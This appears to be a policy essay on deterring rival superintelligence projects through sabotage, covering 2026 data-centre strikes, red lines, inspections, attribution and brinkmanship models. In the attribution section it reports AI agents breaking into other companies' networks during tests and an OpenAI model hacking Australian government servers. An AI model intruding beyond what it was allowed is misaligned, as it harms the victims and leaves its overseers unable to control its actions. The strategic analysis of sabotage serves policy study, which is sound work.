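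This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, and a state that is behind may not need much. If Chinese developers advance at 80% of the American pace, yearly attacks that each delayed the Americans by 2.4 months would keep the gap from growing. With the gap at about three months, a single attack that caused a three-month delay would nearly close it. But the more useful small delays are to a competitor, the less reason it has to reserve sabotage for a rival that crosses a line. The result would be the constant mutual sabotage of Root's game, which leaves both countries poorer and deters neither.

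A state could raise the penalty for defiance by threatening targets other than the rival's AI project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, which are a form of deterrence by punishment and carry a much greater risk of escalation.

Even a successful campaign against data centres would have only a temporary effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that such a campaign would do little to stop improvements in algorithms and chips. Suppose building a dangerous system takes 16 times as much computing power as a state can gather without provoking an attack. If technical progress halves the requirement every year, the state can build the system after four years.

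### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Until 2026, there was almost no direct evidence about attacks on data centres. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the centres supported American military and intelligence networks.

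The strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region. Iran attacked again later in the war. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that in July Iran claimed to have destroyed the company's main site there with cruise missiles. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, a facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had not said when repairs would be finished, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

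These attacks did far more lasting damage than Stuxnet. If Iran's July claim is true, Iran struck Bahrain again about 20 weeks after the first attack, while Amazon was still repairing the damage. Attacks at that rate could keep a site closed indefinitely, because repairs take longer than the time between attacks.

They did not stop Amazon, however. The company told customers to move their work to other regions, and Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that customers had done so. An AI project that depended on one or two large sites would be much more vulnerable than a company with data centres around the world, though a project with spare computing power elsewhere might lose only a few weeks.

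The attacks may also have discouraged future construction. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease, and the deal appeared to have stalled. The attacks are a plausible reason, but there could be others.

Data centres that train AI may also serve other customers, so a strike on a rival's AI project would be harder to keep limited and could also shut down the rival's banks. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the March attacks disrupted banking and payments.

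### Hardening, dispersing and hiding

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fortifying an AI project against sabotage would be too slow and expensive. Putting a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees, and rivals could attack during construction. With competitors only months behind, a state that spent several extra years building underground would probably lose its lead.

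Spreading the work across many existing sites is a quicker option. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training to other facilities, or divide it among distant ones. Mazarr considers the threat of a military attack on AI infrastructure not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

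Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's leading AI projects are easy targets. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which gives off too much heat to be easily housed underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

How many sites a saboteur must disable depends on what it wants to achieve. Suppose a country has 100 equally large data centres and its leading AI project uses ten of them. Destroying those ten would interrupt the project. But if the government could take over any of the other 90, the saboteur would have to disable at least 91 of the 100 to prevent the project from resuming at full speed.

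Sabotage can work without the near-perfect success that a nuclear first strike needs, because a few surviving data centres can do only a little of the work. If a project loses eight of its ten data centres and the government cannot replace them, it runs at about a fifth of its former speed, so a year of work takes about five. Partial sabotage can therefore be very effective against a country with little spare computing power.

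MAIM's defenders want governments to agree not to harden their projects. Such an agreement is difficult because projects need some security. Barnett and Scher observe that a project would have to be secure enough to keep its technology from terrorists, yet open enough for foreign governments to spy on it and sabotage it. Few defences would stop terrorists without also stopping governments. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments might instead agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, which would be easier to check than the quality of a company's software.

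According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state that hardens its project despite warnings gives its rivals "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. Whether it does depends on how often states harden projects for ordinary reasons. Suppose that 20% of large AI projects are bids for dominance and that their owners harden all of them. If owners also harden half of the other projects, only a third of the hardened projects are bids for dominance. If they harden just 5% of the others, the share is 83%. A widely respected agreement against hardening would therefore make violations stronger evidence of hostile intent. Without one, an owner might have fortified a data centre simply in response to the news from Bahrain.

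Better cybersecurity could also make a confrontation more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading projects to be much better protected than today's companies, perhaps with large numbers of AI systems finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. They add that even states with strong cyber forces have seldom managed very damaging cyberattacks in wartime. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state that still wanted to stop its rival would have only missiles left. It might fire them at the wrong building, especially if the rival had begun to hide its most advanced work.

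Some supporters of MAIM would rather leave AI projects open to hackers, because a rival that can't sabotage them by hacking might fire missiles instead. But a government unwilling to fire missiles at a nuclear power would lose its means of sabotage. Good cyber defence could therefore either make war more likely or remove the threat of sabotage, depending on how desperate the rival is.

Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and fortify its AI infrastructure rather than leave it deliberately vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller also favour this kind of resilience. Unlike MAIM, this approach removes the temptation to attack, but it also deprives a rival of its least violent way of stopping a project that really is dangerous.

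### Whether the target would hit back

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear power could deter a rival from sabotaging its AI project. The American government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If sabotage could lead to nuclear war, China might prefer to accept the risk of American domination.

A missile attack would be even riskier. Delaney notes that Chinese long-range missiles do not appear capable of a strike that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear. American commanders would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

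Hendrycks and Khoja say such objections judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. The saboteur does not need to survive an attack and retaliate, and the prospect of losing the project can deter the target even if the saboteur remains anonymous.

Their reply explains why MAIM can work without a secure second strike, but a saboteur may still fear retaliation. Suppose stopping the rival's project is worth 30 units to the saboteur, an attack has an even chance of succeeding, and retaliation would do the saboteur 100 units of harm. The expected gain is 15 units, so the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 15%. If the target has a one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker, and would retaliate half the time after identifying it, the risk is 10% and the saboteur goes ahead. A missile strike that everyone could trace would carry a 50% risk, which is too high.

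Secrecy helps the saboteur avoid retaliation but makes the attack a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early acts of sabotage to show the target that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow. The warning works only if the target realises that someone has attacked it and can guess why. If a training run fails and the developers blame their own software, the project loses time but they learn nothing about a rival's intentions.

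The most damaging covert attack may be the least useful as a signal, because sabotage does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Developers who don't notice a problem for three months lose about three months of work. A saboteur therefore has to choose between causing a long delay and making sure the target recognizes the warning.

Even if the target does not retaliate, it may not back down. Delaney expects most Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than achieving world dominance, which would favour a settlement. The American government would also find it easier to slow down if China accepted limits on its own AI. But American leaders might not want to look weak, and they would be especially unwilling to stop if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

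### Whether leaders would carry it out

Governments regularly spy on each other and break into each other's computers, but they do not bomb foreign companies for training AI. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would break this norm unless they were very sure that a rival was about to dominate them. It would be hard to be that sure, since nobody knows how quickly superintelligence would produce a military advantage.

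Hendrycks and Khoja expect security services to understand the danger, because their job already includes spying on rival AI projects and preparing to disrupt them. Attitudes can also change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and governments may come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war.

However, preparing an attack is different from ordering one. An intelligence agency can spend years inside a foreign network without its government ever deciding to do damage. Governments may also fail to prepare early enough. Barnett and Scher ask whether slow-moving governments would have suitable methods ready when they needed them, and note that even past sabotage of military projects has usually happened in wartime.

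The RAND critics worry most that leaders would carry out these threats too readily. Mazarr quotes the earlier essay's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia and may attack because of a misunderstanding. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise warns that governments may misjudge a rival's progress. A state that expects an attack might also rush to finish its superintelligence first so that it could use the system to defend itself.

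Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to war, but blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that rivals would be frightened even without MAIM, and that clear warnings, inspections and limited sabotage would give them alternatives to an all-out attack. They also reject the RAND critics' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and its rivals as defending themselves.

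This answer is convincing about the measures that improve communication, since frightened governments would benefit from them in any case. It is less convincing about the threats themselves, because a government that announces it will attack certain projects may feel obliged to act on doubtful evidence to protect its reputation.

Mazarr's own alternative is based on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives through many small advances that are uneven across fields. A rival would then never face a single moment when it had to act or be dominated. Leaders would have little reason to carry out a drastic threat, and the threat would not be very believable. Mazarr concedes that a sudden breakthrough could change this.

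The attacks in the Gulf are weak evidence of what leaders would do in peacetime. Iran struck Amazon's data centres after American and Israeli bombing had begun, when it had much less to lose by escalating. Delaney similarly argues that attacking American AI infrastructure would seem far less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. A threat of sabotage that Washington ignored in peacetime could therefore become believable within days of a war breaking out, even if neither country's AI had improved.

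## Knowing when a rival has crossed the line

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project needs a red line, meaning a stated or understood point at which it would carry out the threat. Both sides have to be able to recognise that point. A rival that doesn't know where the line is may cross it by accident, and a government that can't tell whether the line has been crossed may do nothing or attack a project that hasn't crossed it.

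David Abecassis of MIRI sets three conditions for a good red line. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor it, and the two must be able to communicate it clearly. A full-scale invasion of Taiwan would meet these conditions. It would be obvious that an invasion had begun, even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond.

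### Where to draw the line

The clearest candidate for such a line is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². The ban would be strict enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

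A limit this low would be hard to police. If a leading chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100 chips would reach the limit in 58 days, and a government could hide 100 chips in an ordinary server room. A run 100 times larger would need 10,000 chips to finish in the same time, which is much harder to conceal. As algorithms improve, the limit would have to fall to remain effective.

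Governments could instead forbid a dangerous capability, such as expert-level virology or highly sophisticated cyberattacks. That line would be closer to what they fear. But Abecassis points out that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they often extend a model's abilities after training. A company could therefore cross the line by accident and find out only when it tested the finished model. A foreign government would probably find out even later.

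Hendrycks would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. But research becomes automated gradually. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Suppose each step does 3 units of harm to the other state, and responding with sabotage would do that state 15 units of harm. No single step is worth sabotaging, but ten of them do 30 units of harm.

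Drawing the line at full automation might also leave little time to respond. Abecassis says the process could take only days or weeks after that point, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. A government that needs two months to notice, one to confirm and one to act can interrupt a six-month process but not a three-month one.

A general ban on military AI would come too late, since armed forces already use it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, as writing that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". A ban on letting AI attack a rival's nuclear command system is more realistic, but a state could comply with it while building superintelligence.

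| Red line | Clarity | Visibility to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training computation | High | Good for huge runs, poor for small ones |
| A dangerous capability | Depends on agreed tests | Poor without access to the model |
| Fully automated AI research | Low until automation is nearly complete | Poor without inside information |
| An AI attack on nuclear command systems | Fairly high | Often only after the attack, with its source in doubt |

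Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be precise. The United States has threatened a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack without specifying how severe, and no rival has tested that threshold. Governments could start with a somewhat vague line and clarify it through talks, though Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague to deter anyone.

The cyber example is of limited help because, with automated research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened at all. If an attack shut down the American power grid, both would know that something serious had happened and would disagree at most about how serious it was.

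Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would be easier to monitor, but it would also delay many harmless uses of AI, so a state would lose more by complying. In the earlier deterrence calculation, if a state's loss from holding back rises from 30 to 50, the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from 40% to 60%.

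### What outsiders can see

Nuclear programmes leave physical signs. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons generally need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. A test explosion registers on seismometers in other countries. In 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days.

The nearest equivalent to enriched uranium is a stock of advanced AI chips, which are expensive and come from only a few factories. But the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, whereas weapons-grade uranium has few other uses. The nearest equivalent to a test explosion, which is very hard to hide, is the release of a powerful model, but a country can keep such a model private.

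The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that such weak signs are a serious problem for MAIM. American analysts who saw China stockpiling chips might conclude that it was close to superintelligence when it was really preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss an advance that came from better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, which needed far less infrastructure than leading American models, surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

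Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and that the agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying on those laboratories could itself cause a crisis, because a spy who can tell how advanced a project is may also be able to steal its secrets.

The main reply, from Hendrycks and Khoja, is that large AI projects are hard to hide. Their size, heat and lax security make them easy targets for sabotage and also easier to watch.

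A satellite can show that a data centre is large and running hot, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers. To find that out, a government needs information from inside the company, which may be easier for one side to get than the other. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. Washington might therefore be more likely than Beijing to misjudge its rival, and better security at American companies would make Beijing's judgments worse too.

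METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows how hard it is to measure progress even with a company's help. METR estimated that work there had sped up by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9, which could mean anything from almost no change to nearly three years' work done in one. A red line set at a doubling of speed would fall inside that range, so METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it.

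Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could have helped other developers. METR had seen that evidence, but a Chinese official reading the published assessment would have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic would have even more reason to withhold the data from a foreign inspector. Full automation of research would be a much larger change than a doubling of speed and might be easier to recognise, but it would also come much later.

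### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 5% of rivals run a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies catch 80% of these projects but raise false alarms about 10% of the other rivals. Out of 1,000 rivals, 50 would run a forbidden project, and the agencies would catch 40 of them. They would also raise 95 false alarms about the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be right.

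This figure is low even though the agencies catch four out of five forbidden projects, because innocent rivals are so much more common than guilty ones that even a modest error rate among the innocent produces most of the alarms. Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching more projects.

| | Alarms that are right | Forbidden projects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 80% |
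| Agencies catch 95% of forbidden projects | 33% | 95% |
| False alarms fall to 5% | 46% | 80% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 81% | 80% |
| An inspection follows each original alarm | 88% | 72% |

In the last row, inspectors recognise 90% of the forbidden projects they visit and wrongly condemn 5% of the innocent ones. They confirm 36 of the 40 correct alarms and about 5 of the 95 false ones, so four real projects pass inspection. The calculation assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the agencies'. If inspectors relied on the same misleading satellite images as the agencies, the inspection would add little.

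A frightened government might act on an unreliable alarm anyway. In the original example there are about 2.4 false alarms for each correct one, so attacking makes sense to a government that considers a missed bid for dominance more than 2.4 times as bad as a mistaken attack. Arnold worries that governments would see a missed bid as a threat to their existence. They might then attack knowing that such alarms are wrong 70% of the time.

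Fear also changes how analysts read the evidence. A government that believes 20% of its rivals run forbidden projects will think the same alarm has a 67% chance of being right. But if the true share is still 5%, 70% of alarms will be false.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they lead rivals to punish states that comply. Take the earlier example, in which a state gains 10 by defying a threat unpunished, loses 90 if punished and loses 30 by holding back. If intelligence detects 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm, the state holds back as long as it expects its rival to act on more than half of all alarms. If 10% of compliant states also face an alarm, and lose a further 90 when punished by mistake, the state has to expect its rival to act on more than 56%.

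The risk of a false alarm also accumulates over time. If each annual review of a compliant programme has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65%. At 1% a year, it is just under 10%.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent false alarm between the United States and China concerned a ship rather than an AI project. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) revealed that an intelligence report had circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

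American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, but officials called off the operation when they found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was actually carrying. One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately comment.

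Ten days later, Biddle (2026) brought the episode to wider attention in The Intercept with *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and suggested that it could have led to human extinction. The article relies on CNN's reporting, which describes a cancelled boarding. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to fighting, but nobody knows how Beijing would have responded.

An analyst used the chatbot, the military circulated the result, and other officials eventually checked it. The check was needed because even an accurate chatbot can be wrong about most of the ships it flags. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot flags 95% of those ships and 1% of the others. It would be right about 99% of the time, but about 91% of the ships it flagged would be innocent. An analyst who knew only the 99% figure could easily conclude that most of the flagged ships were carrying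 nuclear components.

### When nobody is sure who attacked

A government that discovers sabotage at one of its own AI laboratories may not know which rival did it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem. In the model, several states may attack a defender, who sees unreliable evidence about which one did and wants to punish only the guilty state.

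Suppose the only suspects are China and Russia, the evidence points to the right one 70% of the time, and the defender retaliates if it is at least 60% sure who attacked. If the two attack equally often, the defender is 70% sure whichever one the evidence points to, so it retaliates. Now suppose China attacks four times as often as Russia. When the evidence points to Russia, the defender is only 37% sure that Russia attacked, because a Chinese attack with misleading evidence is more likely. Russia can therefore attack without being punished, and has a reason to attack more. This is how one state's aggression encourages the others in the model.

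Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues show that demanding too much certainty can weaken it. Suppose a defender is 70% sure of the culprit and would retaliate. It then orders an investigation that finds proof half the time if the suspect is guilty and never if the suspect is innocent. If the investigation finds no proof, the defender's confidence falls to 54% and it does not retaliate. The investigation therefore protects innocent suspects but lets a guilty one escape half the time.

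Detecting more attacks can also backfire if they are hard to attribute. Suppose a certain kind of damage was clear evidence of a Chinese attack until new sensors started to detect Russian attacks that leave the same traces. The defender is then less sure which attacks came from China. Reducing false alarms does not have this drawback.

Sabotage may still deter the owner of a dangerous AI project even if the saboteur is anonymous, because the owner loses the project either way. But a government that wants to protect its own laboratories by threatening retaliation has to know who attacked them.

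AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could also launch an attack that nobody ordered. Biddle reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed internal tests in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI taking hostile action without any political decision to do so.

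When AI agents can commit intrusions by accident, tracing an intrusion to a country is no longer enough to show that its government ordered it. If a rival's government orders four intrusions a year and its companies' agents commit six more by accident, each has only a 40% chance of being deliberate, even if the victim traces all ten perfectly. A victim that required 60% confidence would never retaliate, and the rival could pass off its deliberate attacks as accidents.

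The victim could close this loophole by holding governments responsible for everything their companies' agents do. Governments would then have a strong reason to make companies contain their agents. But the victim would sometimes have to punish a government for an attack it had not ordered and might have tried to prevent, which could start a war neither side wanted.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

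In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published proposals for reducing this danger. According to AsiaOne, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

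Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each government could apply the phrase to whatever it was already doing. Even with a definition, a rival could not easily check who was in control before an attack. The bans would mainly make clear that an autonomous attack was a violation, and give governments a reason to prevent one.

Another proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, a rival might treat the response as an attack, and the exchange could escalate before any human understood it. With a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. But an aggressor could say the same, so the government would be more believable if it also stopped the AI involved and shared records of what it had done.

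The existing hotline hasn't worked well. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She adds that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. An automated cyber exchange could be over in minutes, before Chinese officials were ready to talk.

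Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals, but Trump and Xi took up part of them at the White House later that month. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The American statement used the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one used "AI", although the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference may be harmless here, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. It would matter a great deal in a red line, because most researchers use the word for systems far more powerful than today's.

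Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the arrangement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control because it has no enforcement or verification and does not limit AI development. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misunderstand each other. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because they might threaten American leadership.

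Before the next summit, in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must remain under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails"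 that the Chinese account does not mention. BigGo Finance also reported that Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports just before the meeting.

The channel could help with an accident like the Australian breach if somebody answers. It would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship unless American officials had used it to ask about the cargo before boarding. It also does not let either government check how close the other is to superintelligence.

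### How inspections could help

Scher and colleagues describe a more ambitious system in which governments would track new chips from the factory, find existing ones through company reports, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspect suspicious sites. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient today but concede that the political will does not exist. They also warn that monitoring will become harder if chips spread more widely.

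Random inspections work best against large projects that are spread across many sites. Suppose that a country has declared 100 data centres, inspectors visit 20 at random, and they recognise a forbidden project whenever they see part of it. They have about a 90% chance of finding a project spread across ten of those sites, but only a 20% chance if it uses one. Dispersing a project therefore makes it easier for inspectors to find, even though it protects the project from missiles. Random visits to declared sites will never find an undeclared site, so inspectors would also need good intelligence about where else to look.

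*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections from a rival. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat, and it wants the inspections to find that out. But even without that threat, a government that has stayed within the limits has a reason to accept inspections, because they make a mistaken attack on it less likely. In the detection example, inspections reduce its chance of being wrongly condemned from 10% to 0.5%.

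Inspections could also expose trade secrets, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. Governments might reduce this risk by using an AI inspector that examined a data centre's records and reported only whether a training run had exceeded the agreed limit. Arnold points out that such tools do not exist yet and may not be ready in time. Each government would also have to be satisfied that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

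## When a threat of mutual ruin can be believed

A state that cannot stop its rival's AI project by sabotage could still threaten war, the last step on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But a war between nuclear powers could also ruin the state that started it, so the rival has good reason to doubt the threat.

### Why the threat looks empty

Suppose one state, the threatener, would lose 60 if its rival obtained superintelligence, and the rival would gain 20. Each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. The rival moves first and either stops its project or continues. If it continues, the threatener either accepts the result or starts the war.

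| | Threatener | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stops | 0 | 0 |
| Rival continues, threatener accepts | −60 | 20 |
| Rival continues, threatener starts a war | −100 | −100 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last choice. Once the rival has continued, the threatener gets −60 if it accepts this and −100 if it carries out the threat, so it accepts. The rival can work this out beforehand, so it expects 20 from continuing and 0 from stopping, and it continues. The threat of −100 would easily have stopped the rival if the rival had believed it.

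Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist, described much the same game in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg says threats are usually a little implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or be irrational. A threatener can make a threat more believable by committing itself irrevocably or by staking something it would lose if it backed down. It can also make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational itself.

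Threats to retaliate after a nuclear attack have the same weakness, but it is less serious. A country that has already lost 95 out of 100 can lose at most another 5 by retaliating, and anger or standing orders might be enough to make it retaliate. A country that has lost an AI race still has its cities, and in the example it would have to sacrifice another 40 to punish its rival. A threat of nuclear war over AI is therefore harder to make believable than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

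### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's answer was that a state can threaten a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance" (Schelling, 1980). A government might put its forces on alert or send warships close to the rival's. A collision, a false alarm or a frightened commander could then start a nuclear war that neither government had chosen. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising this shared risk to put pressure on a rival.

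History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's illustration of two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, because both would fall. But if one moves closer to the edge, where the ground is slippery, the other has a reason to give in.

How far each side will go depends on its critical risk, the highest chance of disaster it would accept rather than give way. The threatener loses 60 by giving way and 100 in a disaster. If it runs a risk r of disaster and the rival then stops, it loses 100 × r on average, so it will accept a risk of up to 60 / 100, or 60%. In general, a threatener that would lose W by giving way has a critical risk of W / 100.

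The rival gains G = 20 if the threatener gives way and no disaster happens, and gets zero by stopping. Continuing is worthwhile when

(1 − r) × G − r × 100 > 0,

so its critical risk is G / (G + 100), or about 17%. This is the threshold from the earlier deterrence calculation, with a shared disaster in place of punishment.

Working backwards from the end of the contest shows why the rival should give way first. Suppose the two governments take turns either giving way or taking a riskier step than the last. The threatener starts with a 5% risk of disaster, and each later step adds 5 percentage points, so the rival must answer with 10% and the threatener with 15%. The rival would refuse a 20% step even if it were certain to win the dispute. The threatener knows this, so it is willing to take the 15% step. The rival therefore knows that a 10% step would only expose it to more danger before it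 gave way. It does better to give way at once, or to stop the project before the crisis begins.

Now suppose the rival also expects to lose 60 by stopping, perhaps because the threatener would then build superintelligence first. Its critical risk becomes

(20 + 60) / (20 + 100) = 80 / 120,

or about 67%. The rival will now outlast the threatener, whose own limit is still 60%. The threatener has the advantage only if the rival expects to lose less than 52 by stopping.

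### When neither side knows the other's limit

If both governments knew each other's critical risk, there would be no crises, because the one with the lower limit would give way immediately. In Robert Powell's brinkmanship models from the late 1980s, each state is unsure of the other's resolve and may keep going in the hope that the other will give way. The more resolute state doesn't always win, because it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and give way first.

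Suppose the threatener doesn't know whether the rival's limit is 17% or 67%. It can take a step with a 20% risk of disaster. If they survive it, a rival with the lower limit will stop, while one with the higher limit will continue and the threatener will give way. Let h be the chance that the rival has the higher limit. The threatener expects to lose

20 + 0.8 × 60 × h

by taking the step, compared with 60 by giving way at once. The step is worthwhile if h is below about 83%. A threatener that was 80% sure its rival would not yield would still run a one-in-five risk of nuclear war.

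Small steps can also take a state further than it would have agreed to go at the start. Three steps with risks of 5%, 10% and 15% together carry a 27% chance of disaster. A rival willing to accept at most a 17% risk would have refused all three at once. But it might accept each step in turn if it kept expecting the threatener to give way next, since the risks it has already survived no longer affect its choice.

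In 2015, Powell published another model of brinkmanship, in which states also decide how much military force to use. More force makes a state more likely to win a limited fight but makes the fight more likely to escalate. A government trying to stop an AI project faces the same trade-off. For example, covert sabotage might have a 30% chance of stopping the project and a 2% risk of nuclear war, while a missile strike might have an 80% chance and a 30% risk.

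| | Loses 60 if the project succeeds | Loses 20 if the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −60 | −20 |
| Covert sabotage | −43 | −16 |
| Missile strike | −38 | −33 |

The more frightened government prefers missiles only if it puts the risk of war below about 35%. Nobody could estimate that risk accurately enough to be sure whether it was above or below 35%.

### If losing seems as bad as ruin

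A threatener that would lose 100 if its rival obtained superintelligence has a critical risk of 100%. In the two-step game, it would lose nothing more by starting the war after the rival had continued, so even a threat of certain ruin is credible. The main condition for believing such a threat is that the threatener sees losing the race as at least as bad as the war.

But the threat can be useless if the rival holds the same belief. If the rival also expects to lose 100 by stopping, its critical risk is (20 + 100) / (20 + 100), or 100%. It may believe the threat completely and still have no reason to obey, because stopping would be as bad for it as the war. A threat of ruin therefore works best when the threatener dreads losing and the rival does not. The threatener could help reduce the rival's fear of losing by offering to stop its own project too. If the rival believed the offer and expected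 to lose nothing by stopping, its critical risk would fall back to 17%.

Leaders may not think that losing an AI race is as bad as nuclear war. Tan describes the first state to reach AGI as "effectively liquidating the sovereignty of the second mover", but in Tan's equations, a follower in a winner-takes-all race gets zero if the leader's AGI is aligned and loses D in a catastrophe. On those assumptions, a loser would much rather accept defeat than ruin itself.

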